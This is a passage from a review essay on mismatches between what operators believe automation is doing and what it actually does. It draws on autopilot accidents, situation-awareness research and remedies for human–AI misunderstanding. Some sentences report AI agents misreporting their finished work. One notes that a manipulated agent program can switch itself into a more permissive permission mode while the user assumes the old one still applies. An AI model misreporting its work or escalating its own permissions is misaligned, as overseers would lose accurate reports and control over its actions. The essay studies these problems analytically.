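| Told to level off below other traffic, but the autopilot climbs because the speed is near its maximum | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| A gust briefly pushes the aircraft over its maximum speed, and the autopilot disconnects just below the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Told to speed up while descending, but the autopilot levels off | 9 | 8 | 1 |

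These figures come from the records of individual pilots. They differ slightly from those in the paper's summary, where eight pilots missed the first conflict and everyone noticed the third.

The first conflict came soon after take-off, when the pilots were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. In the second, the aircraft was about to level off, so the pilots were already watching the altimeter when it showed a diagnostic cue. Even so, they took between 3 and 37 seconds to make their first useful action. The two conflicts also differed in their alerts and always came in the same order, so the differences cannot be attributed to workload alone.

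In the third situation, most pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only one said he had understood it. The others thought the autopilot had failed, when it was working as designed. The method assumes that pilots know the autopilot's logic. This assumption failed even though conditions were unusually favourable, since the pilots had practised the situation shortly before. Pizziol and colleagues suggest that this situation was harder because it combined two hidden changes.

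The experiment supports the claim that these three conflicts can trouble real pilots. It does not show how many conflicts the method misses, because it included no situations that the method had declared safe. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that the method finds every conflict.

The two approaches would detect different problems in the Asiana accident. The crew did not notice hold mode, which fits the pattern of an unseen transition. The pilot also misunderstood what the autothrottle does after a manual override, and only a model of his beliefs would reveal that.

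### Where the operator's model comes from

Both approaches require assumptions about the operator. Rushby argues that a plausible generic model is enough to find a design that invites errors, without knowing any particular pilot's exact beliefs. Training manuals are a good source for such a model. Comparing a model taken from the 737's manuals with the autothrottle's behaviour after an altimeter fault might have exposed the problem on Turkish Airlines 1951, if the analyst had thought to include the fault. But pilots also learn from experience and may simplify what they were taught. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, conclude that extracting an accurate mental model from a human operator remains difficult. They cite a proposal to start with questionnaires and refine the model until it is the smallest one that is safe to operate with.

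Barshi and colleagues note that the operator's model can also decay with time and lack of practice, and that fatigue and stress can degrade it further. A design that passes the comparison with a freshly trained pilot might fail with the same pilot at the end of a long night. Designers could repeat the comparison with parts of the operator's model removed, but they would have to guess which parts a tired pilot loses.

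*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation* (2025) presents a method that learns a finite-state description of the operator from a cognitive architecture, a program that simulates human thinking. The method revises the description when a simulation contradicts it. This avoids writing the description by hand, but the result can only be as realistic as the simulated person.

These methods mostly leave out workload. Rushby says his approach does not address excessive demands on attention, and Wang and Pinto call formal models of workload relatively unexplored. A search can therefore find a sequence of events that leads to an error state without showing how likely a busy operator is to follow it.

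Size is the other limit. A machine with 20 independent on/off settings has $2^{20}$ states, or about a million. If the operator keeps track of ten settings, the operator's model has $2^{10}$ states, and together they make up to

$$2^{20} \times 2^{10} = 2^{30} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

composite states. Each further setting doubles the total, and a second operator with a separate model multiplies it again. Many combinations may be unreachable, as in the small example, and Rushby reports that programs in other fields routinely examined tens of millions of states even then. Designers can also simplify. Rushby's model records whether the aircraft is near its target and leaves out its exact altitude, which kept every version to between 7 and 14 states. For this reason Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe the method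 as proving things about an "appropriately scaled" model. If the designer leaves out the state that causes the trouble, a clean result says nothing about it.

### The parts of a language-model system that have modes

A language model does not have a short list of modes, and its next action can depend on the whole conversation so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, too many for any program to search. Even with unlimited computing power, finding the error states would require someone to specify what the machine will do in each state and what the user expects. Nobody can do this for every conversation, for example by labeling whether "pagination" means numbered pages or infinite scroll in each one.

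*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies model checking to language models, but only on tasks where each decision depends on the current state alone. In one example, a taxi moves around a grid, and its state consists of its position, its fuel and whether it has a passenger. The tool turns each state into a prompt, reads an action from the model's answer and explores only the states that this action can lead to. It then checks the result against a safety requirement. The restriction rules out conversations with a user, where decisions also depend on earlier messages.

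For agents, the more promising approach is to model the software around the language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes states made up of facts such as whether a user has logged in or the agent has exceeded its budget. It treats the language model as a component that may choose any available action. If no choice can lead to a forbidden state, designers do not have to predict what the language model will choose.

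Permission modes suit this approach well because developers name them and can list them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists "manual", "plan" and "auto" among a coding agent's modes. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every subscription plan, whereas earlier versions did so only on some. A user whose plan did not previously default to auto mode may be used to approving each command and may never have chosen a mode. After an update, a new session can start in auto mode while this user still expects to be asked. The composite state is then (auto, "will ask first"), and the user could discover the error when the agent carries out the next risky request without asking. A designer could find this sequence in advance by treating the update as an event.

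*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) discusses whether to offer many precise but confusing modes or five or six that each provide one simple guarantee. It also proposes testing every combination of permission rule and mode to confirm that the strongest refusal always takes effect. One of its warnings, about outside agent programs, resembles the autopilot's unannounced capture. If such a program controls its own permission mode, someone who manipulates it can get it to switch to a more permissive mode, and the user would still think the old one applied.

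Some modes don't reliably determine how an agent will behave. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system in which an agent that is refused access may ask the user for permission, suggest a workaround or have the system infer which permissions it needs, depending on the mode. The system sets the mode through instructions to the language model, which might not follow them. A transition table for this system can therefore list the access check as definite but has to mark the agent's response to a refusal as uncertain.

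Tools and workflows can also have states that can be listed. *ToolGate* (2026) keeps an explicit record of trusted information and checks conditions before and after each tool call. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, moves its planning agent between analysis, asking the engineer and an accepted plan. The engineer must approve the plan before the agent can hand it on. An analyst could compare these states with what engineers think they are approving at each point. The comparison would cover who may act and when, but not what the agent assumed during analysis. For example, the developer who wanted numbered pages could have understood the agent's permissions perfectly and still received infinite scroll.

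## Detecting divergence while the work is under way

Knowing that an autopilot can mislead pilots is not enough to determine whether it is misleading a particular crew. That requires finding out what the operator believes at that moment, either by asking or by inferring it from the operator's gaze, body or actions. Most methods for this come from research on situation awareness. They measure how well a person understands the world, which is not quite the same as whether the person and the AI system understand it in the same way.

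### Asking the operator

The easiest method is to have operators rate their own awareness after a task, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) questionnaire. An operator who has not noticed a divergence has no reason to give a low rating. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, reports that most comparisons found no significant correlation between SART and tests of what operators knew. The ratings appeared to reflect confidence and workload instead. People might also rate their awareness higher because they had performed well.

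The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley published in 1995, tests knowledge directly. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions such as how high the aircraft is, which mode is active and where the aircraft will be in a minute. The score depends on how many answers match the simulator's record. *Measuring Situation Awareness* identifies 38 tools, finds the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, and suggests it as current best practice despite concerns about how practical it is. Experimenters can't use it during a real approach to land because they can't pause the flight. SAGAT also depends on memory because the displays are hidden, so it can underrate a pilot who doesn't memorise a figure because she knows where to read it.

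The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the main measure is how long a correct answer takes. An operator who understands the situation should either know the answer or know where to look. The delay before accepting the question is a rough measure of workload. SPAM could in principle work outside a simulator, but its questions compete with the task for the operator's attention. A question about airspeed also reminds the pilot to check the airspeed, so it may correct the lapse the experimenter wanted to measure.

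Both methods depend on asking the right question. Suppose an experimenter had frozen Asiana 214's approach at 500 feet and asked for the airspeed. A pilot could have correctly answered 137 knots. If the experimenter had instead asked what would happen if the speed fell to 130, the pilot flying would presumably have said that the autothrottle would add power. Only the second answer reveals the mismatch, and an experimenter would probably ask that question only if they already suspected it. Formal comparison before use could identify possible mismatches, which SAGAT could then test for in real pilots.

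Neither method is an alarm, so neither has a false-alarm rate in the usual sense, but both can be judged by how well their scores predict performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association. A strong association would be surprising, because many wrong beliefs, such as 737 pilots' belief about the left altimeter, make no difference on most days.

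### Eliciting a mental model

Researchers can also try to draw out the operator's whole understanding of a system. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, describes methods including observation, interviews and surveys. The most common are conceptual methods, such as sorting cards or drawing a map of how the important concepts relate. The researcher can then compare one person's map with a colleague's or with a reference map.

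A similarity score can hide the difference that matters. Suppose a pilot and an instructor each draw ten links between parts of the autoflight system, and nine are the same. They have drawn 11 different links, so the overlap is 9/11, or about 82%. But if the instructor's tenth link is that hold mode stops the autothrottle from controlling speed, the pilot's map lacks the fact that Asiana's crew needed.

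Interviews can show what an operator expects to see and why. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, asked ten highly experienced airline pilots how they monitor difficult situations. They arranged the answers in four columns: the pilot's understanding, the values it led the pilot to expect, the resulting actions and the displays involved. In one case, a pilot enters an air pressure of 30.22 instead of 29.22, which makes the altimeter read 1,000 feet too high. Because 30.22 looks like an ordinary value, pilots can recognize it as wrong only if they have followed the weather at the destination and know what range to expect.

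These interviews took place away from the flight deck and record what skilled pilots say they do. *The role of shared mental models* cites Donald Norman's distinction between a system, the engineer's model of it, the user's model of it, and the researcher's model of the user's model. A researcher only ever has the last of these. The review adds that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and that asking a question can change the answer. For example, asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is may make them more sceptical of it.

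### Looking at a mode and understanding it

Eye tracking avoids interrupting the operator. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used it in a study of airline pilots published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The pilot beside them acted as an experimenter, and air traffic control instructions came from another location. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and how they flew, and afterwards tested their understanding of the automation.

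The flight included events that could cause confusion, such as a late runway change and instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed path. Three times, the experimenters also made the display show the wrong mode for that phase of the flight.

Mumaw and colleagues give figures for how often pilots failed to look at a new mode, taken from a report published in 2000 that appears to describe the same experiment.

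| How the mode changed | Changes that pilots did not look at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot changed it | 34% |
| It changed by itself, as the pilot could expect | 31% |
| It changed by itself, less expectedly | 40% |

Pilots failed to check about a third of the changes they had made themselves. They checked the less expected changes least often, although these were most likely to contradict their frame. The data/frame theory would predict this, because people look for what their frame leads them to expect, but the difference in how often they checked is modest.

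A second study, by Björklund and colleagues in 2006, found a similar rate. Six crews made 12 simulated flights from Amsterdam to London in a 737, during which the mode changed 521 times. Of the changes for which the researchers had eye data, pilots did not look at 40% within 20 seconds. Airlines often train pilots to call out each new mode so that both pilots know about it, but these crews made only 146 callouts, and in 114 of them the pilot had not looked at the mode display first. These pilots were apparently announcing what they expected the display to show, but a colleague who heard the callout would take it as evidence that someone had checked.

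Looking at the display did not guarantee understanding either. When the experimenters showed the false modes, pilots looked at them in 31 cases and called out the error once. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either did not take in what they saw or did not know enough about the modes to recognise it as wrong. Some pilots may also have noticed the label and explained it away without saying so.

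Another event produced a real error in flight. During the cruise, the autopilot was in VNAV ALT, which holds an altitude, so the aircraft would not start down at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that it was in VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the programmed descent. Of the other 16, nine looked at the displayed mode, which was wrong, and did nothing. For the remaining seven, either the pilot did not look or the eye tracker lost the data. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* reports that many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level.

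Engineers have proposed cockpit systems that track a pilot's eyes after an automatic mode change and draw attention to the change if the pilot seems unaware of it. The two studies suggest how a simple version would perform. The 737 crews had about 43 mode changes per flight. If they left 40% of these unchecked for 20 seconds, an alarm for each unchecked change would sound about 17 times on a short flight. Many of those alarms would concern changes that the pilots had made themselves and understood. But the alarm would have stayed silent for the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and left the mode unchanged. Neither study tested an alarm, so these figures are not measured false-alarm or miss rates.

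Gaze can mislead in other ways. A pilot can fixate on a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio, and can notice a moving airspeed tape from the corner of an eye. Mumaw and colleagues describe an experiment with 12 crews in which some pilots ignored certain instruments for more than 30 seconds with no overall harm to their performance. In another experiment, pilots shifted towards short glances that suggested they were searching for information only when they had noticed an automation surprise. A system that relied on this pattern to detect divergence would therefore miss divergence that pilots had not noticed.

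### Physiological signals

Sensors on the head could in principle measure awareness without pausing the task or asking questions. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to estimate changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both as possible alternatives to SAGAT. They collected EEG data from 29 people and fNIRS data from 24 during a complex task, and 18 people provided both. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed how such signals relate to direct tests of awareness, because it was unclear which signals could predict it.

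Even a signal that predicted SAGAT scores perfectly would show only that a pilot could answer, say, 70% of the questions correctly, not which 30% the pilot would get wrong. It might usefully warn a supervisor that someone was tired or overloaded. But a pilot who calmly believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed may produce much the same signal whether or not that belief is correct.

These methods can answer a related question with high accuracy without being close to measuring beliefs. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a program that used eye movements to identify, with 97% accuracy, which of two pilots was flying and which was monitoring. The most useful clues were how often and how long a pilot looked at the tracking task. The two roles require different work, so different eye movements are unsurprising. But two pilots in the same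 role can look at the same instruments and believe different things about them.

### Inferring intent from actions

Actions are better evidence than glances, because someone who takes the right action at the right time has usually noticed and understood what called for it. Mumaw and Billman say appropriate control actions may be the "gold standard" for evaluating attention and awareness, but they also advise testing the understanding behind an action. The MD-88 captain correctly levelled off after overshooting his altitude, but still mistakenly believed he had failed to arm the altitude capture.

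A program that infers intent works backwards from an operator's actions to the goal that would explain them. It then predicts what the machine will do and checks whether that serves the goal. In the MD-88, the captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and had set that altitude. When he turned the vertical speed wheel, a program could infer that he wanted to climb faster but still stop at 5,000 feet. It could calculate that the autopilot would now climb without a limit, and warn him. The warning would not depend on whether he believed the autopilot would still level off. But if he had just accepted a higher altitude by radio and not yet entered it, the same warning would be a false alarm.

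Singh and Mahmoud (2020), in *NLP-Based Approach for Predicting HMI State Sequences Towards Monitoring Operator Situational Awareness*, propose learning what operators normally do instead of writing down their goals. Their system, meant for places such as power station control rooms, treats the successive states of a control panel, including the operator's inputs, like words in a sentence. It then predicts the next states using methods from machine translation. If the panel behaves as predicted but the operator does not, something may be wrong with the operator's understanding. If the panel itself departs from the prediction, the operator can be expected to act differently too. They tested how well two kinds of neural network made the predictions but left an alarm based on them to future work, so they give no false-alarm or miss rate.

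Because this approach compares an operator with typical operators, it would flag someone who sensibly departs from routine in an emergency and miss a mistake that most operators share. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the crew chose the right-hand autopilot after a fault on the left, as many 737 pilots with the same training might have done.

Air traffic controllers know the path they have cleared an aircraft to fly, so they already compare its expected behaviour with its actual behaviour. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of voluntary safety reports for 2012 and found 234 in which automation had surprised an airline crew. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Pilots were first to detect 78% of the problems overall, but controllers were first to detect 63% of the course deviations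 and 24% of the altitude deviations.

Crews could report only surprises that somebody had noticed, so these figures are not detection rates. They do show the value of an observer with a different source of information. The controller could see an aircraft turning the wrong way without knowing anything about the autopilot's modes or the pilot's beliefs. But a controller can detect a mismatch this way only after it has changed the aircraft's path.

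Decision Research argues that different causes of automation surprise need to be detected in different ways. Eye tracking might show that a pilot has not seen the current mode, but a pilot who has seen it and misunderstands what it does will look attentive, and may reveal the problem only through an answer or an action.

### The operator, the machine and the truth

SAGAT scores an answer by comparing it with the true state of the simulated world. This is the right comparison for situation awareness, but it can miss a frame mismatch. Suppose someone had asked the Turkish crew how high they were as they left 2,000 feet. They could have read the correct height from the right-hand display and received full marks while the autothrottle was using a height of −8 feet.

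The table compares three cases. The second uses invented heights and assumes that the autopilot has the same wrong pressure setting as the pilot's altimeter.

| Case | Operator | Machine | True state | Operator compared with the truth | Operator compared with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty altimeter on the Turkish 737 | About 2,000 ft | −8 ft | About 2,000 ft | Correct | Mismatch |
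| Wrong pressure setting | 4,000 ft | 4,000 ft | 3,000 ft | Wrong | Match |
| Hold mode on the Asiana 777 | The autothrottle is controlling speed | The autothrottle is not controlling speed | The autothrottle is not controlling speed | Wrong | Mismatch |

An experimenter in a simulator can record all three and make both comparisons. In real operations, a monitoring system may have the machine's inputs and some evidence of what the operator believes, but it rarely has an independent measure of the true situation, so it can detect that the two differ but not which is wrong. A monitor that treated the machine as correct would have wrongly warned the Turkish crew that they had misjudged their height. A second altimeter helps, but if the two altimeters disagree and there is no other evidence, there is no way to tell which is right.

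Many tasks with language models have no true state to compare with. The developer who asked for pagination and the agent that built infinite scroll did not disagree about a fact, so detecting the mismatch required comparing what the developer wanted with what the agent was building.

Researchers have no agreed measure for comparing a person's understanding of a situation with an AI system's. They can compare two colleagues' concept maps because both people can draw one. *The role of shared mental models* found that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures were holding back the study of shared mental models between people and AI. In the same year, the National Academies found limited research and guidance on evaluating human–AI teams at the limits of an AI system's abilities. *Measuring Situation Awareness* sorts its tools into self-ratings, observer ratings, probing techniques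 and physiological measures, all of which measure people, so even a perfect version of any of them would not measure the AI system's understanding.

### A language model's account of its own assumptions

A user can get some indication of how a language model understands the situation by asking what it is assuming. The answer takes seconds to get and is easy to read, but it is useful only if it predicts what the system will do. It can fail to do so by being false or by leaving out the assumption that matters.

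Tang and colleagues (2026) found cases of agents misreporting their work, which is a reason to expect that some of the assumptions agents state will also be false. An agent can check a claim about finished work by running the feature, but an assumption is harder to check because there may be no file or log that records it. Tang and colleagues' logs do not show how often stated assumptions are false.

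Omissions may be a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiment suggests that agents rarely ask before breaking a constraint nobody told them about. They might leave such a constraint out of a list of assumptions for the same reason. Asking an agent for the list might reveal more than waiting for it to ask questions, but the experiment did not test this.

It also matters whether the user asks before or after the model does the work. A plan the model states beforehand becomes part of the text it works from, so it may influence what the model does next. An explanation given afterwards may be a plausible reconstruction from the same conversation. An early plan can also go out of date. In 2025, Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their own first answers after receiving new information, so a model might acknowledge a correction and still carry the old assumption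 into its work.

A developer can test a stated assumption without knowing whether it matches anything inside the model. If an agent says that it will ask before deleting files, the developer can give it many tasks that involve deletion and count how often it asks. If it asks in all of $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For 100 runs this gives a limit of about 3%. An agent that deletes files a thousand times a month could still do so without asking about 30 times. The limit applies only to tasks similar to those in the test. To check an assumption about one job, such as what "pagination" means, the developer can instead ask for the opposite and see whether the code changes.

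When a record exists, it is better evidence than the model's account. Permission settings, commands and edited files show directly what an agent was allowed to do and what it did. The developer can use the account to decide which records to read first.

The agent's statement also has to distinguish the two frames. The agent is equally likely to say "I will paginate the memes" whether it intends numbered pages or infinite scroll, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't help the developer tell which one it means. "The reader will see more memes by scrolling, and there will be no page buttons" would have revealed the mismatch before the agent wrote any code.

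## Preventing and repairing divergence, and what it costs

Most remedies for divergence require some of the operator's attention, which the operator may not have to spare. They differ in when they require it and in which step between a mismatch and a bad outcome they interrupt.

| Remedy | Step it interrupts | Attention it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the machine's goal and next action | The operator expects the wrong behaviour | A glance at the right moment |
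| Reading back an interpretation | Both sides take an easy reply for understanding | A short exchange for each instruction |
| Stating the purpose of a request | The machine fills a gap with its own assumption | A sentence or two before the work starts |
| Judging before seeing the advice | The advice becomes the operator's anchor | A full decision every time |
| Showing evidence for and against several hypotheses | The operator considers only one explanation | More evidence to compare |
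| Having the AI system ask | The machine acts on a doubtful assumption | An interruption, perhaps at a bad time |

### Showing what the machine will do next

An intent display shows the machine's goal and next action, so the operator doesn't have to work them out from a mode label. On Asiana 214, a line such as "autothrottle will not keep 137 knots" would have directly contradicted the pilot's belief, whereas "HOLD" did so only for someone who already knew what the mode did. But the crew would still have had to read the line, and none of the three pilots had noticed "HOLD".

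In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, a review of research on conflict between people and AI, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) report that displays showing a machine's goals and reasoning have improved performance, situation awareness and the calibration of trust in various domains, but not in every study. They add that watching an opaque machine-learning system work may increase the user's workload with little benefit.

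Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a related display with 40 drivers in a simulator. The car steered and kept its speed until it reached a limit, such as a sharp bend, missing road markings, hard braking in a traffic jam or thick fog. It then handed back some or all of the driving. One group had a basic visual display. The other could also see how close the automation was to its limits, heard sounds and felt feedback through the steering wheel.

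The researchers tested the drivers' knowledge near the start and at the end of three weeks of driving sessions. Averaged over the two tests, the group with the fuller display scored 6.2 out of 10 on the automation's limits in bends, compared with 4.3 for the other group. It also scored higher on the limits in traffic jams, though both groups scored below 4. Yet these drivers handled bends and traffic jams no better than the others. They did better only in fog, where they stayed about 0.30 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others, although they knew no more about the automation's limits in fog. Perhaps the sounds or the steering wheel helped them there, but the experiment did not test the signals separately. The fuller display also raised the drivers' workload ratings from 16.2 to 21.6 on a scale that runs to 60.

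### Reading back a meaning and giving a reason

Pilots repeat a controller's instructions so that the controller can correct a mishearing. Correct repetition shows that the pilot heard the words, but not that both sides mean the same thing by them. A pilot with the wrong pressure setting can correctly repeat "4,000 feet" and then level off at 3,000. To read back an interpretation, a person states what they are going to do and why, so that the other person can object.

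*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) gives an air-defence example of what an ordinary read-back leaves out. A software agent wants to send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one, track 313, but the human operator orders the friendly aircraft to fly a patrol instead. The operator may know that someone else is already dealing with track 313, or may not have noticed it. The agent may also be following an old rule that new tactics have replaced, allowing crews to ignore aircraft that are not heading towards friendly forces. If the agent only repeats the order to patrol, the operator and agent still won't know which of these is true. If it replies "patrol, leaving track 313 unidentified because it is not hostile", the operator can correct the mistake or look at the track.

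Wray and colleagues propose that the agent keep separate models of its own beliefs, what the operator probably believes, and what it thinks they both believe. It could then read back only the points on which the models differ. They have not tested the design, and the agent's model of the operator could be as wrong as the operator's model of the agent.

The operator could also have given the reason with the order. "Patrol, because another crew has track 313" takes a few more words and makes the operator's intent clear. A stated purpose can also guide the machine in cases the requester did not foresee. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical physics teacher who asks an AI assistant for practice questions on Newton's third law and sets a target of 80% correct answers. A student reaches 85% but cannot explain why the forces are equal and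 opposite, or apply the idea to swimming. The teacher wanted understanding that carries over to new problems, but the assistant was given only the target. If the teacher had stated the purpose, the assistant would have had a reason to test for that understanding.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents kept to constraints far more often when the instructions included them, which supports stating constraints. The experiment did not test stating the purpose, which leaves more to interpretation. Stating either one takes the requester time before the work starts, when they may have more to spare.

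### Judging before the advice appears

If advice anchors people, designers can make them think about the problem before they see the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such "cognitive forcing functions" to checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine and aviation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

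| Result for picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI gave wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting or clicking. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point improvement on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. It rose by one point, which suggests that the forcing designs made people less accurate when the AI was right.

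Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that users often found the most effective designs in earlier work frustrating or cumbersome, but the ratings in this experiment were milder. On a five-point scale, participants rated their willingness to use the system frequently at 3.6 with the forcing designs and 3.8 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that picks a design by user ratings might therefore pick the one that protects users least from wrong advice.

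*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that, in a writing task, participants who had to compose their own response before seeing the AI's were no better protected against its false content. They also found the extra step too much effort, and when they no longer had to do it, they relied on the AI more. The paper recommends requiring a first attempt only when the AI does not display high confidence. This would save effort, but it would not help against a classifier that displays high confidence when it mistakes a pen mark for a sign of melanoma.

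Answering before seeing the advice also takes time. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster than people who answered first.

Even without time pressure, people need something to base their first judgment on. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online studies in which 90 people each decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone decided before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their mind. For the first decision, some had only charts of the proposed landing, while others also had the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle that the AI used. In the second study, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. People with the extra information agreed with its wrong advice significantly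 less often, though their rate of agreement fell only towards 40%. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

Srivastava and colleagues made some participants grade each landing chart as good, bad or maybe. The grading tended to make the task less pleasant and had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Because the studies had no time limit, they do not show whether a busy operator would look at the extra information.

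### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

An aid can also leave out the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed "evaluative AI", in which people choose which hypotheses to explore and the system supplies evidence for and against each. The aid may suggest possibilities or rule out unlikely ones, but it does not have to choose among them. In data/frame terms, it helps people compare frames instead of elaborating the first one they get.

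*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this with 302 people who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

| What participants saw | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Differed from the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
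| Evidence about all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the AI's prediction reduced agreement with its mistakes about as much as showing evidence for all three prices did. The extra evidence mainly helped people reach the AI's answer when that answer was right. People who saw it took about 18 minutes, the same as the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better.

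Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the ordinary recommendation, the aid with three hypotheses reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If both matter equally and $q$ is the share of predictions that are wrong, the aid comes out ahead when

$$20.6\,q > 6.6\,(1-q),$$

or when $q$ is above about 24%. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, which they might not. It also counts every departure from a wrong prediction as a gain, although the person may have chosen another wrong price.

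The evidence itself can mislead. In a follow-up study in which people explained their choices, the evidence about one house pointed clearly to a medium price, but the actual price was high. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium. An aid can list several hypotheses and still evaluate all of them from the same inadequate inputs.

The 2025 skin-cancer prototype by Zheng and colleagues goes further by letting the doctor change the evidence. A doctor can correct a misidentified feature (such as a pen mark labelled "streaks"), mark a suspicious area or add a diagnosis, and the software updates its assessment. But the software still could not use a patient's report that a mole has grown. The prototype is a demonstration, and there are no data on whether it improves diagnoses or how much of a doctor's time it takes.

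### What an AI system can do itself

An AI system can take on some of this work by stating its important assumptions, pointing out evidence that doesn't fit and asking when it is unsure. Jain and colleagues propose combining all three, but they have no data on their proposal. Software outside the language model would record the premises a decision depends on and mark each as draft, contested, committed or rejected.

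In the physics example, the premise "a high drill score means the student understands" would start as a draft and become contested when the student failed to explain the law. The software would then block the move to harder material until a short test settled the premise or the teacher overrode the block and accepted the recorded risk. To save the teacher time, the software would show only the doubtful premise, the conflicting evidence, what would change if the premise were false, and one or two ways to settle it.

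Such a record could stop an operator or an agent from explaining away one anomaly after another, because each explanation would remain visibly marked as unproven. But someone has to write a premise down before the software can mark it as contested. An agent that takes "pagination" to mean infinite scroll may not treat this as an assumption, and so may not write it down.

Developers' published guidelines also cover when an AI system should make assumptions or ask questions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell an assistant that gets an unclear request to make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to ask when they are genuinely ambiguous. For long autonomous tasks, it suggests that Claude find a way to ask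 a person and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices clear and reversible. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

Both companies therefore want their models to balance asking questions against getting on with the work. OpenAI's guidance on unclear requests places more emphasis on stating assumptions, while Anthropic's guidance on long tasks places more on timing. Neither sets a numerical threshold. Guidelines also don't guarantee behaviour. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that models from both companies often worked through vague tasks in its tests without asking anything.

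### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule makes the balance explicit. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent has misread the request, $L$ the cost of the resulting error, $r$ the chance that the answer corrects the misreading and $c$ the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

$$p \times L \times r > c.$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a misreading, the error would waste 60 minutes, and an answer has a 50% chance of correcting the misreading. Asking then has an expected benefit of $0.10 \times 60 \times 0.5 = 3$ minutes, which justifies a two-minute interruption but not a ten-minute one.

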